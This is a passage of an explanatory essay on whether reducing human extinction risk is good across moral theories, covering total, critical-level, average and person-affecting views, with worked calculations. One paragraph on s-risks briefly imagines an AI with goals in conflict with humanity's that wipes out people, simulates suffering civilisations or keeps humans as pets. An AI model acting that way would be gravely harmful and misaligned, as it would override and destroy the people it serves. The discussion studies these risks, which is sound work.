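# Is reducing the risk of human extinction good on every moral view?

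## What has to be true for preventing extinction to be good

Over the past two decades, a field of research has developed on the possible causes of human extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews that field and separates threats that have little to do with human activity, such as asteroid impacts, from threats that people create, such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced AI that escapes control. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment that people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce.

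Most people assume that reducing the risk of human extinction is good, partly because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill billions. But the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023) that billions of people will also die if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The difference is that others will outlive them. So if extinction is bad over and above the deaths, that must be because it prevents whatever would have followed. Some philosophers doubt that this would be bad. David Benatar holds that it would be better if there were no more people, and Todd May takes seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable because of what people do to animals.

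### The value of survival

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. An "outcome" here is, very roughly, a complete history of the world, and "better" means better from no one's point of view in particular. A population axiology covers outcomes that differ in who exists, how many exist and how well their lives go. Extinction changes all three, so arguments about it quickly become arguments about population axiology.

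Nobody knows how the future will go, so the comparison is between gambles. The usual way to value a gamble is by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. A future with a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of being worth −1,000 has an expected value of 90 − 100 = −10, although it would very probably turn out well.

Now let p be the probability that humanity dies out, S the expected value of the world if humanity survives, and E its expected value if humanity dies out. The expected value of the world as things stand is (1 − p)S + pE. An effort that lowers p by an amount d, and changes nothing else, moves d of probability from E to S. It is therefore worth

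d × (S − E).

The bracket is the value of survival. A separate term covers the effort's side effects, such as making war less likely. Since d is positive, the sign depends entirely on whether S is greater than E, and a change in either can flip it. The numbers below are invented, and the last column assumes an effort that cuts the risk by one percentage point (d = 0.01).

| S: expected value if humanity survives | E: expected value if humanity dies out | S − E: value of survival | Worth of the effort |
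| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | +1 |
| −20 | 0 | −20 | −0.2 |
| −20 | −50 | 30 | +0.3 |
| 100 | 150 | −50 | −0.5 |

For someone who expects the human future to contain more bad than good, preventing extinction is bad if E is zero. But E need not be zero, because other animals would live on and some other civilisation might eventually settle space in humanity's place. In the third row, the human future is bad, but preventing extinction is still good because the alternative is worse.

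Only the difference between S and E matters, so adding 1,000 to both would change nothing. The question is therefore separate from whether human history has been worth it. Mogensen compares only worlds that share the actual past, and sets aside Schopenhauer's remark that the Earth would have been better off as lifeless as the moon. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, likewise defines the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. The word "painlessly" excludes the suffering of those who die. In a real catastrophe that suffering would lower E, so even someone who sees no value in future generations existing has a reason to prevent extinction by plague or war.

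Three long assessments of S − E recur in this debate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's 2018 essay, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, considers the future with humanity, then the universe without it, then the side effects of particular efforts. It concludes that reducing extinction risk ranges from neutral to extremely positive on most consequentialist views (views that judge acts by their results). A detailed critique of the essay accepts that the far future matters but rejects much of the rest, arguing that happiness may be unable to make up for extreme suffering and that descendants with recognisably human values could still cause a great deal of it. Mogensen mostly avoids forecasting and examines what a range of axiologies, and then a range of theories about risk, would imply.

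### Welfare and the zero level

Most of these arguments depend on welfare, meaning how well a life goes for whoever lives it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use the word broadly, to include pleasure and pain, satisfied preferences, and more complex goods. Non-human welfare counts too. On a common view, every being that can feel good or bad has moral status, and Mogensen lets any being with moral status contribute to the value of the future.

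The zero level is the lifetime welfare above which a life is worth living and below which it is not. It applies to whole lives, so a life with some terrible years can still be well above zero. Unlike the zero on the scale for whole worlds, the zero level for lives makes a great difference. Suppose a billion future people would each live at +5. If the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it, those people make the outcome better. But if the zero level is actually six units higher, the same people with the same experiences are each at −1, and they make the outcome worse.

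### Extinction risk, existential risk and s-risk

An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, according to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, and it has always covered more than extinction. Greaves gives three examples in which people survive: a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population permanently at subsistence level, a totalitarian regime that advanced technology makes permanent, and climate change that drastically shrinks the number of people the Earth can support.

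An argument for reducing existential risk is therefore not automatically an argument for reducing extinction risk, as Greaves's attempt to define the wider notion precisely shows. On one definition Greaves considers, an event is an existential catastrophe if it lowers expected value by more than some large fraction (say 90% or 50%) of the loss from immediate painless extinction. But if the value of survival is negative, that loss is negative too, and an event that changed nothing would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves assumes for simplicity that extinction is enormously bad. Someone who rejects this can still think that a permanent world dictatorship would be a catastrophe, but Greaves grants that they would need a different benchmark.

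An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has occurred on Earth. This is close to the definition in *S-risks* (2017), a talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing such outcomes. The group's later introduction to the subject instead measures suffering relative to the size of the long-term future, and the group now refers to "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering. The 2017 definition could include a huge and overwhelmingly happy civilisation, since it might contain more suffering than Earth ever has. In practice, people often use the term for outcomes worse than extinction, according to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

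A disaster can involve human extinction, astronomical suffering (an s-risk), both, or neither. *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* illustrates this with an AI whose goals conflict with human ones. The AI could cause both by wiping out humanity and then simulating many suffering alien civilisations, or only extinction if it stopped after wiping out humanity. It could also fill the universe with severe suffering while humans survive. Or it could keep people as something like pets, which would stunt the future without causing extinction or immense suffering.

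Both 80,000 Hours and the Center on Long-Term Risk judge the worst s-risks to be much less likely than extinction. That is relevant to S but doesn't settle whether S is positive or negative. In the earlier gamble, for example, a one-in-ten chance of disaster was enough to cancel a nine-in-ten chance of a good future.

Human extinction is also distinct from the end of all sentient life. Mogensen gives the example of an engineered pandemic, which would be unlikely to threaten animals distantly related to us, since pathogens cross less easily between genetically distant species. If such a pandemic killed every human, the oceans and forests would still be full of creatures that can suffer. An argument that a lifeless planet would be better than this one therefore doesn't by itself show that human extinction would be good.

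### Who counts as humanity

Suppose that someday no human bodies remain, but computers run billions of minds that were copied from human brains and are still much like them. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord would say that humanity had survived. Greaves, similarly, worries about the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life." The word "premature" is needed because physics guarantees that such life will end eventually. A successor species or an AI could carry on what matters, on Earth or elsewhere, provided it had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special.

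In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns defends a narrower definition, which requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. Uploaded minds would not count, however well their lives went. The argument for requiring bodies is that it matters to humans that their own kind makes the art and does the science, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos. On this definition, humanity would also end if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, or if every person led a wretched life, even though people would still be alive.

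This definition is awkward for working out the value of survival, though it is partly right, since few people who want humanity to survive would be content with either of those futures. If a world of universal wretchedness does not count as survival, it moves from S to E. The worst human futures then count in favour of preventing "extinction", and survival looks good partly because of how the word is defined. It is better for "survival" to describe who exists and leave open how they fare.

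Mogensen does not think one definition suits every purpose. Someone who wants to conserve an existing thing of value will care whether descendants resemble present people in mind and body. Someone who cares about which values govern the future might accept very alien descendants, as long as they became alien for good reasons. Mogensen also suggests a practical way to avoid much of the difficulty, by asking whether humanity survives to a date in the not too distant future. The nearer the date, the less likely it is that either humanity or *Homo sapiens* will have ended without the other.

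### Which surviving future to compare with

S covers everything after the chosen date, including later chances of extinction, so choosing a near date does not imply that humanity ends just after it. If the risk stayed at one in ten every century, for example, humanity could expect to last about ten more centuries, and S would be the expected value of a future of roughly that length.

A remaining puzzle is what to compare extinction with. Suppose an engineered virus kills everyone in some year. The most similar history in which humanity survives that year might be one in which the virus works a little more slowly and kills everyone the year after. Extinction in the earlier year is almost no worse than that, and the same reasoning would apply to extinction at any date.

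Mogensen answers with a parallel from Jeff McMahan's work on the philosophy of death. A young person steps absentmindedly off the kerb and a bus kills her. If we judge how bad this was for her by comparing it with a slightly weaker crash that leaves her badly injured and kills her a few weeks later, her death hardly seems tragic, which is absurd. McMahan instead proposes imagining the cause completely absent while keeping as much as possible of her life up to then, so that she crosses the road and goes home. Mogensen likewise compares extinction with a history in which the virus never gets loose, rather than one in which it falls just short of killing everyone.

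The proposal works less well when the cause has already shaped much of the past. It is hard to say how a person's life would have gone without an illness that had weakened her for years. Climate change raises the same problem, because removing it means changing much of actual history, and Mogensen gives no exact rule for how much to remove. The method also leaves out many futures in which a disaster nearly causes extinction and civilisation collapses. Leaving them out is reasonable when judging how bad an extinction would be, but less so when judging a particular effort to prevent one. Some efforts, such as a stocked refuge, save humanity only after the disaster has struck, and the value of S has to be the value of the futures those efforts produce.

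Evidence that humanity will survive can also mislead us about the value of preventing extinction. If we learned that humanity would still be alive in three centuries, that would suggest that people had become cautious and cooperative, and so that their future was bright. But preventing one catastrophe today does not make people cautious or cooperative. Greaves distinguishes two ways of adjusting probabilities that correspond to this difference. Conditioning treats an event as something one has learned, while counterfactual imaging treats it as something that happens and adjusts only for what the event would itself cause. In Greaves's example, the public discovers that a dictatorship has secretly become permanent. Conditioning on the discovery makes the future look far worse, though the discovery did no damage. Greaves leans towards imaging but does not claim to have a conclusive argument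 for it. Imaging seems clearly right for evaluating an effort to prevent extinction, since the effort is meant to cause survival.

### Sign, priority and permission

If S is greater than E, reducing extinction risk is good, side effects aside, but it is not necessarily the best use of anyone's effort. In the first row of the table, S is 100, E is zero and the chance of extinction is 10%. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 1, while raising S from 100 to 102 without changing the risk is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Which of these is easier to do is an empirical question, and the sign of S − E does not affect the answer. So when Brauner and Grosse-Holz recommend that altruists make extinction risk a prominent priority, they also need the premises that the work is urgent and that a small amount of it has a large effect. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie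 and Eden 2025) concludes that mitigation is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models.

Even if preventing extinction were bad, it would not follow that anyone may hasten extinction. An axiology ranks outcomes, and what people may do depends on more than that ranking unless results are all that matter in ethics. Mogensen explicitly does not assume that they are. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, who has defended the idea that an empty world would be better, thinks it fine to argue that people should stop having children, but he rules out both engaging in violence and advocating it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* says that someone can believe some suffering is too bad for any happiness to outweigh without thinking extinction desirable all things considered, and that how extinction comes about can also matter. Even someone who looked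 only at results would have to consider the risk of failure, because killing virtually everyone is very hard and an attempt that fell short would leave survivors in a wrecked world.

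## Views that add up or average the welfare of everyone

On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more total welfare. So if future lives are good, extinction is worse the more of them it prevents. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) quantify this reasoning and argue that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. A version of the paper appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection by supporters and critics of longtermism, edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

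### The total view's four premises

The argument depends on counting future lives as much as present ones. If we discounted welfare by 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count about one twenty-thousandth as much as a life today. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument. Almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided, and in one survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, only 38% favoured a rate of zero.

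The argument also requires a very large number of future lives. If humanity lasts a million years, as a typical mammal species might, with ten billion lives per century, there will be a hundred trillion (10^14) future lives. In a *Summary* of the paper, Elliott Thornley gets the same figure from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years at that population. Greaves and MacAskill also cite much larger estimates of 10^27 lives if people settle the Solar System and 10^45 if digital minds fill the Milky Way.

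These huge scenarios may be unlikely, but they can still account for most of the expected number of future lives, which is the number used to calculate expected value. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves that number, while a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years makes it about a hundred times larger than 10^14. Greaves and MacAskill therefore use 10^24 as their main estimate. They also run the argument with 10^18 and 10^14, for readers who doubt that space settlement or digital minds will happen.

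What we do now must also be able to change the odds of extinction. Most effects of our actions fade or become unpredictable, but extinction is permanent, and a humanity that avoids it may last a very long time. Even a small change in the odds can therefore have lasting effects. For example, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million on tracking asteroids by 2012, and Greaves and MacAskill estimate that each $100 cut the risk of extinction by 5 × 10^-16. That amounts to an expected 500 million extra lives if 10^24 future lives are at stake, but only 0.05 if 10^14 are. Spending $100 on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives. Most of the big asteroids have since been found, so further tracking does less per dollar. It still saves more lives in expectation than bednets on Greaves and MacAskill's two larger estimates of the lives at stake, but not on the smallest, 10^14. The same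 is true of their figures for pandemic preparation.

The paper calculates the value of reducing extinction risk by multiplying the reduction in probability by the number of lives to come. If 10^14 lives are to come, lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is worth 10^-8 × 10^14 = 10^6 lives, or a million. If 10^24 lives are to come, the same reduction is worth 10^16 lives, or ten quadrillion.

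The remaining premise, that future lives will be good on average, determines whether survival is good or bad. Write N for the expected number of future lives and w for their average welfare, and suppose for now that a world without humans has a value of zero. The value of survival is then N × w, which is positive exactly when w is positive. If w were −1 instead of +1, the cut in extinction risk that was worth a million lives would be as bad as it had been good, and a larger future would make it worse. Greaves and MacAskill explicitly assume significantly positive welfare, and they accept that reducing extinction risk stops being good if the future is bad in expectation. For that case, they point to efforts to influence how advanced AI turns out, which could improve a long future that will happen anyway.

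The average welfare w also depends almost entirely on the largest futures, because they contain nearly all of the expected lives. Suppose there is a 99% chance of 10^14 lives at +5, and a 1% chance of 10^27 lives spread across the Solar System at −0.001. The first possibility adds about 5 × 10^14 to the expected total and the second subtracts 10^22, so the total is negative even though the good future is far more likely. Mogensen cites a survey in which about 84% of people described themselves as very or quite happy. Some philosophers suspect that people exaggerate in such surveys. Even if they don't, their answers are decent evidence about a future resembling the present but rather weak evidence about 10^27 lives in space. Anyone who relies on the size of the largest futures therefore needs a view about how well the lives in them would go.

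### The repugnant conclusion and critical levels

Ten billion people with a welfare of +100 each have a total welfare of 10^12. Twenty trillion people at +0.1 each have a total of 2 × 10^12, so on the total view the second population is better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The total view implies that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

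Mogensen thinks the real choice between human survival and extinction could resemble this puzzle about imaginary populations. Human civilisation displaces wild animals. If their lives are barely worth living, and enough more of them would exist without us, the total view could favour a world without people. Some versions of the view avoid this conclusion by ranking certain goods in human lives above any amount of simple pleasure.

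Critical-level views block it by raising the bar. A new life improves the outcome only if its welfare exceeds a critical level c, so the value of an outcome is the sum of (welfare − c) over everyone in it. For N people with average welfare w, that is

N × (w − c).

This is the total view when c = 0. If c is positive, adding people whose lives are worth living can make the future worse.

Mogensen gives an example from the economist Robin Hanson, who imagines an economy run by software copies of human minds. Most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that exist for minutes or hours to do one task and then end. A spur's life might be pleasant, but it is so short that its lifetime welfare can hardly be high. Suppose the critical level is 5, and the future holds one billion long-lived people at +20 and ten billion spurs at +1. The long-lived people contribute 1 billion × (20 − 5) = 15 billion,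 and the spurs contribute 10 billion × (1 − 5) = −40 billion. The future is therefore worth −25 billion, even though everyone in it has a life worth living. On the total view, the same future is worth +30 billion.

Besides avoiding the repugnant conclusion, a positive critical level favours long, unified lives over many fragments. With a critical level of 2, one life at +10 contributes 8, while two lives at +5 contribute 6. For this second reason, the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson suggested a lower critical level for animals with little sense of their own past and future, falling to zero for those that live only in the present. But then a large enough number of ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any number of flourishing people. This is another form of the repugnant conclusion, so the second reason for a positive critical level conflicts with the first.

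A positive critical level also has an ugly consequence. With c = 5, a million people in agony at −100 contribute −105 million, while a billion people with mildly good lives at +1 contribute −4 billion, so the second population counts as worse. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call this the Strong Sadistic Conclusion and note that any view that adds up a number for each life must accept either this or the repugnant conclusion. Neither seems to me obviously easier to accept, and the choice matters here because it determines how good future lives have to be for survival to be worth having.

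Prioritarians also add up a number for each life, but they give more weight to benefits for those who are worse off. If a life at +10 counts as 6 and a life at −10 counts as −15, a future with equal numbers of each is bad, though its total welfare is zero. Survival is therefore good only if there are more good lives for each bad one than the total view requires.

### When everyone else's welfare matters

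On the average view, the value of an outcome is its total welfare divided by the number of individuals who ever live. An extra life is good if it raises the average and bad if it lowers it, so whether humanity should survive depends partly on lives that nobody can now affect.

Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average welfare of +4, and that survival would add another 100 billion at +3. The average would fall from 4 to 3.5, so survival would be worse than extinction on the averaging view. But suppose we also count 10^17 past animals with an average welfare of zero. The average before any future people is then almost zero, and adding people at +3 raises it. Counting animals that died millions of years ago therefore reverses the verdict, even though the human future is the same.

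The average can also be negative, and then adding miserable lives can count as an improvement. In Parfit's case Hell Three, tyrants torment most of the population and truthfully promise that any new children will suffer slightly less than their parents. On the average view, it would be better to have the children. Most philosophers find this absurd, but ordinary people are less consistent. In experiments by Mogensen and several colleagues, participants who compared concrete populations tended to favour adding unhappy people if this raised the average, but they tended to call the idea bad when asked about it in the abstract. Mogensen argues that if wild animals have had bad lives on average, the average view could favour human survival even if future lives were slightly worse than nothing.

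Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views. They multiply average welfare by a function of population size that keeps rising but levels off, so extra good lives matter a great deal when the population is small and very little when it is large. For example, suppose the function is N / (N + 100 billion), where N is the population size, and average welfare stays fixed at some positive level. Doubling the population from 10 billion to 20 billion then raises the value of the outcome by about 83%, but doubling it from 10 trillion to 20 trillion raises it by only 0.5%.

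### Large background populations

Tarsney and Thomas show that extinction is often more than a modest concern on the average view, even though no number of future people can push the average above their own level. They compare raising ten billion existing people from +1 to +2 with creating some number of new people at +1.5. If nobody else has ever existed, raising the existing people is better on the average view however many new people there could be, because creating new people always leaves the average below 1.5.

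But there may also be a background population, meaning individuals who will exist at the same welfare levels whatever anyone chooses. If it contains ten trillion individuals at zero, and the number of new people is 100 billion, then raising the existing people's welfare gives an average of about 0.002 and creating the new people gives about 0.016, so creating them is better.

The algebra is short. If a background population of size B has average welfare b, adding N people with average welfare w changes the overall average by

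N × (w − b) / (B + N).

When B is much larger than N, the denominator is close to B, so the change is proportional to N × (w − b), which is the critical-level formula with b as the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the average view and variable-value views both come to rank outcomes this way as the background grows. For the average view, they can calculate how large the background must be. There is no such threshold for variable-value views in general, because the function of population size can take arbitrarily long to level off (Tarsney and Thomas 2020, an earlier version of the paper).

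Real background populations are probably large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate very conservatively that more than 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Even after they discount these animals heavily for small brains and short lives, about 10^13 remain. Extraterrestrials could add far more. The universe is at least 100 times larger than the part humans could ever reach, so if civilisations are scattered through it, at least 99% of them are beyond our influence.

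To see how this affects the importance of preventing a catastrophe, Tarsney and Thomas suppose that ten billion people live now at welfare level +1, and that 10^17 people will live later at +2 unless a catastrophe prevents it. They set the background average at zero and the risk of catastrophe at 50%, then ask how much present welfare would be worth giving up to lower that risk slightly. Their exchange rates imply the following for a risk reduction of one in a billion:

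| View | Background population | Largest loss of present welfare worth accepting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | None | 0.0000002% |
| Average | 10^13 | 0.0004% |
| Average | 10^20 | 2% |
| Critical-level, with c = 0 | Any | 2% |

In the second row, the background population is much larger than the present generation but still much smaller than the possible future population. The welfare of ten billion people among ten trillion has little effect on the average, so it counts for less against the future. In the third row, the average view is almost indistinguishable from the critical-level view.

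On the average view, a large background makes preventing extinction very important, but whether it is very good or very bad depends on whether future people will be better off than the background average, b. Tarsney and Thomas assume that they will be. If they will be worse off, preventing extinction is very bad for the same reason. If the background consists mostly of small wild animals, b is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative, so future people could easily be better off than that. If it consists mostly of advanced alien civilisations, nobody knows what b is.

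A defender of the average view could leave out past and unreachable lives and average only over those that present choices might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the appealing aim of making the world as a whole better. The restriction also puts people with identical values in conflict. Suppose Ann must create either one person at 0, who will die before Bob chooses, or one person at −1, who will still be alive then. Bob will later create either three people at +5 or one person at +6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob ignores that life and creates the one person at +6. Ann counts both lives, so for her the average is 3. If Ann creates the person at −1, Bob creates the three people at +5, because that gives an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. Ann therefore creates the person at −1, since 3.5 is better than 3. Yet both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by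 three people at +5 to this outcome.

Large background populations also weaken one of the main reasons for holding the average view, which is that it avoids the repugnant conclusion when we compare whole populations. If the background population is large enough and its welfare is at zero, then on the average view, adding a vast number of lives barely worth living can be better than adding a smaller number of excellent ones.

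### How later risks shrink the value of survival

The figure of a million lives is based on the assumption that there will be 10^14 future lives, which means humanity would have to survive for about ten thousand centuries. That requires the risk of extinction to be very low in nearly all of them. Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, has made this argument using a simple model that Toby Ord and Tom Adamczewski also developed. Muñoz Morán sets out and extends the model in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*.

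Suppose that every century has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/r centuries, counting this one, so survival is worth v/r. With a risk of one in five and ten billion lives per century, that is five centuries and 5 × 10^10 lives, instead of 10^14 lives. Lowering the present risk by one millionth of a percentage point is then worth 500 lives instead of a million.

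In this model, a higher risk of extinction does not make preventing extinction more valuable, though people who think the risk is high usually assume it does. Suppose an effort removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. It lowers the probability of extinction this century by f × r, and multiplying that by v/r gives a gain of f × v, which does not depend on r. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value. If the effort instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, a higher lasting risk makes it less valuable.

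The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. Ord argues that humanity acquired the power to destroy itself before it had the wisdom and institutions to handle that power, and that such a dangerous period can last only a few centuries before humanity either reduces the risk or is destroyed. If humanity survives this "time of perils" and the risk then drops, it could have a very long future. In one of Muñoz Morán's examples, humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction over the next hundred years and then a risk of 0.01% a year, up to a limit of ten thousand years. Halving the risk for the next five years is then worth about 28.6 years of a world like the present one. If the risk never fell, the same reduction would be worth only about 2.5 years.

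Growth in the value of civilisation raises the estimate even more than falling risk does. Muñoz Morán also considers an effort that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. If risk and yearly value stay constant, the effort is worth a little over four hours of the present world. If risk instead falls after a time of perils, it is worth about three days. If yearly value also grows with the cube of time, as other researchers have assumed in modelling expansion into space, it is worth about 55,000 years. A second dangerous period later would reduce that figure by only about a fifth.

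So the reply can restore enormous values, but it relies on forecasts that the risk will fall a long way and stay low. The largest figures also depend on a forecast that civilisation will keep expanding, and Greaves and MacAskill themselves mention the possibility that the population will peak around 2100 and then decline indefinitely. Thorstad's argument does not refute any of these forecasts, but it shows that the astronomical figures depend on them and that a high risk today is no evidence for them.

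All this affects the size of the value of survival much more than whether that value is positive or negative. In the simple model the value is v/r, which has the same sign as v because r is always positive. Muñoz Morán considers only futures in which v is not negative. If v were negative, high later risks would make survival less bad by cutting a bad future short.

The value of survival can change sign only if some periods are good and others bad. Suppose the next two centuries would each be worth −1, perhaps because of how people treat animals, and every later century would be worth +1. With an extinction risk of one in ten per century, the value of survival is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. With a risk of one in two, it is −1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −1, because humanity would probably die out before the good centuries arrived.

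## Views on which creating happy people is not a benefit

On every view so far, creating a person who is happy enough can make the world better. Many people doubt this. When a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, nobody seems to be worse off. Person-affecting views start from that thought and hold that what matters is how outcomes affect particular people, so creating happy people is not in itself an improvement.

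The procreation asymmetry is the claim that adding a miserable life makes things worse but adding a happy life does not make them better. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) explains its appeal in terms of victims. If we create someone whose life is bad, that person is our victim and can complain about what we did, but if we don't create a happy person, no one exists to complain.

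Person-affecting views disagree about cases in which different people would exist depending on what we choose. Suppose we can create either Eve, with lifetime wellbeing of +1, or someone else, with +10. On a narrow view, either choice is fine, because Eve would have a good life and could not have had a better one. On a wide view, we ought to create the better-off person if we create anyone. This matters for the long run, because most of what we do eventually changes who is born. On a narrow view, a policy that leads to a happier set of people in the 23rd century, instead of a different and less happy set, benefits nobody. Thomas does not choose between the two views. The wide view seems right about two possible children, but few people would object to someone who created a contented horse instead of a much happier human.

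On either kind of view, the 10^14 or 10^24 happy lives that make up most of the value in the total view's calculations do not count in favor of survival. The harm extinction would do to people who are already alive still matters, as do the miserable lives that survival would bring.

### The deaths of people now alive

About 8 billion people are alive, and they have roughly 40 years left on average. A one-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all therefore saves, in expectation, 0.01 × 8 billion × 40 = 3.2 billion years of life. This calculation includes no future people. It assumes that death harms people by depriving them of good years, which some philosophers deny.

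On these views, extinction amounts to a very large number of deaths. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models someone who faces a constant annual risk m of dying individually and a constant annual risk M of dying along with everyone else. The chance of being alive after t years is (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t, so a purely selfish person has no reason to treat the two risks differently. The difference matters only to people who care about their descendants, because children can survive their parents' individual deaths but not extinction.

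As on the total view, later dangers reduce the benefit of surviving now. If m is 2.5% and M is zero, people can expect to live about 40 more years. If M is also 2.5%, they can expect only about 20, so preventing extinction this year gains them half as much. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe in a high risk of extinction will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

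Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated the cost of saving years of existing people's lives by reducing extinction risk. There were then 7.6 billion people, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so Lewis assumed that extinction would deprive them of an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and removes one hundredth of the risk, which lowers each year's risk by about one in a million. After accounting for uncertainty in the inputs, he estimated that each year of the project would save about 330,000 years of life, at a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per life-year, with a mean of $9,200.

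Lewis thought this compared well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries but badly with the best global health programmes. The gap with those programmes is large. Greaves and MacAskill use a figure of $4,000 per life saved by bednets, which is $80 per year of life if each person saved lives another 50 years.

Lewis's figures for the risk and for the project's effect are both cautious guesses, though. A commenter on the essay suggested a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and supposed that $1 billion of safety research would remove one hundredth of that risk. This would save 8 million lives in expectation, at $125 each. At 40 years per life, that is about $3 per life-year, roughly one three-thousandth of Lewis's mean. As Lewis says, anyone who accepts such numbers disagrees with him about the facts rather than about population ethics.

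Other commenters thought that Lewis had left out the largest benefit, which is that efforts to prevent extinction usually also help prevent lesser disasters. Those disasters are much more likely than extinction, and if only present people count, a pandemic that kills 99% of people is 99% as bad. One commenter guessed that including this benefit could raise the value of such efforts tenfold. Critics also doubted that an average year of human life is good, and pointed out that a catastrophe might kill animals too. Lewis answered the first doubt with surveys in which most people call themselves happy.

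The estimate also depends on which people count. If only people alive today count, preventing a catastrophe in ten years is worth less than preventing one now, because some of them will have died by then. Applied strictly, this view also implies that there is nothing wrong with planting a bomb that will go off in a thousand years. Some person-affecting views therefore count everyone who will exist regardless of what we do. But this includes almost nobody who has yet to be conceived, because small changes in the timing of events lead to different children. The harm to the bomb's victims can make planting it wrong only on views that treat the people in one possible future as counterparts of the people in another, as wide views do.

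None of this is a reason to prevent an extinction that happened because everyone freely stopped having children. Nobody would die early, so the 3.2 billion life-years would not be lost. The last generation might still have a hard and lonely old age, which would harm existing people.

### Risking extinction for the sake of the living

The interests of people now alive can also favour taking a risk of extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers AI that far surpasses humans and that might either kill everyone or cure ageing. Without it, Bostrom assumes, people have 40 years left on average. If it goes well, everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and can expect another 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching it gives people more expected years than never launching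 it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

This number depends on the 1,400 years and on counting each of them fully. If superintelligence would extend remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk falls to 33%. Most people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying now, which suggests that extra years matter less to them the more they already have. If the value of extra years diminishes at the rate Bostrom takes from health economics, the break-even risk for 1,400 years is about 93% in this simple comparison. Discounting lowers it much more, to about 44% if people discount future years at 3% a year and face a constant death rate.

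In Bostrom's later models, the choice is when to launch superintelligence, rather than whether to launch it now or never, because safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. The models assume that one person in forty dies each year without superintelligence, so if the risk is now 20%, a year's delay benefits people on balance only if it lowers the risk to about 18% or less. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Discounting usually lengthens the best delay. Bostrom often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can study the actual system during the pause.

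The death rate of one in forty seems too high for judging short delays. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, a fall in the risk from 20% to about 19.4% would justify waiting a year. The average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most of the deaths come late in that period, and assuming a constant death rate places many of them too early.

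Existing people's interests also conflict. Someone with a one-in-five chance of dying this year gains from a year's delay only if the delay removes nearly all of the 20% risk, while a healthy young person can wait much longer. Many living people want their families to continue, and a count of their own life-years leaves this out.

Bostrom deliberately excludes future generations from the analysis. He cites his earlier work, which counts them and reaches the opposite result, that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. On the total view, reducing the risk by one percentage point far outweighs the lives lost during a delay. On a view that counts only present people, extinction is one cause of death among others, and an effort to prevent it can lose more years of life than it saves.

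### Does the asymmetry favour extinction?

The procreation asymmetry still gives weight to future people whose lives would be bad. The philosopher Nils Holtug imagines the last few people on Earth deciding whether to have children. If they went on to have billions of descendants, some would surely be miserable. The asymmetry treats that misery as a reason against creating them but gives no weight to the happiness of the rest, so it seems to imply that it would be better if humanity died out.

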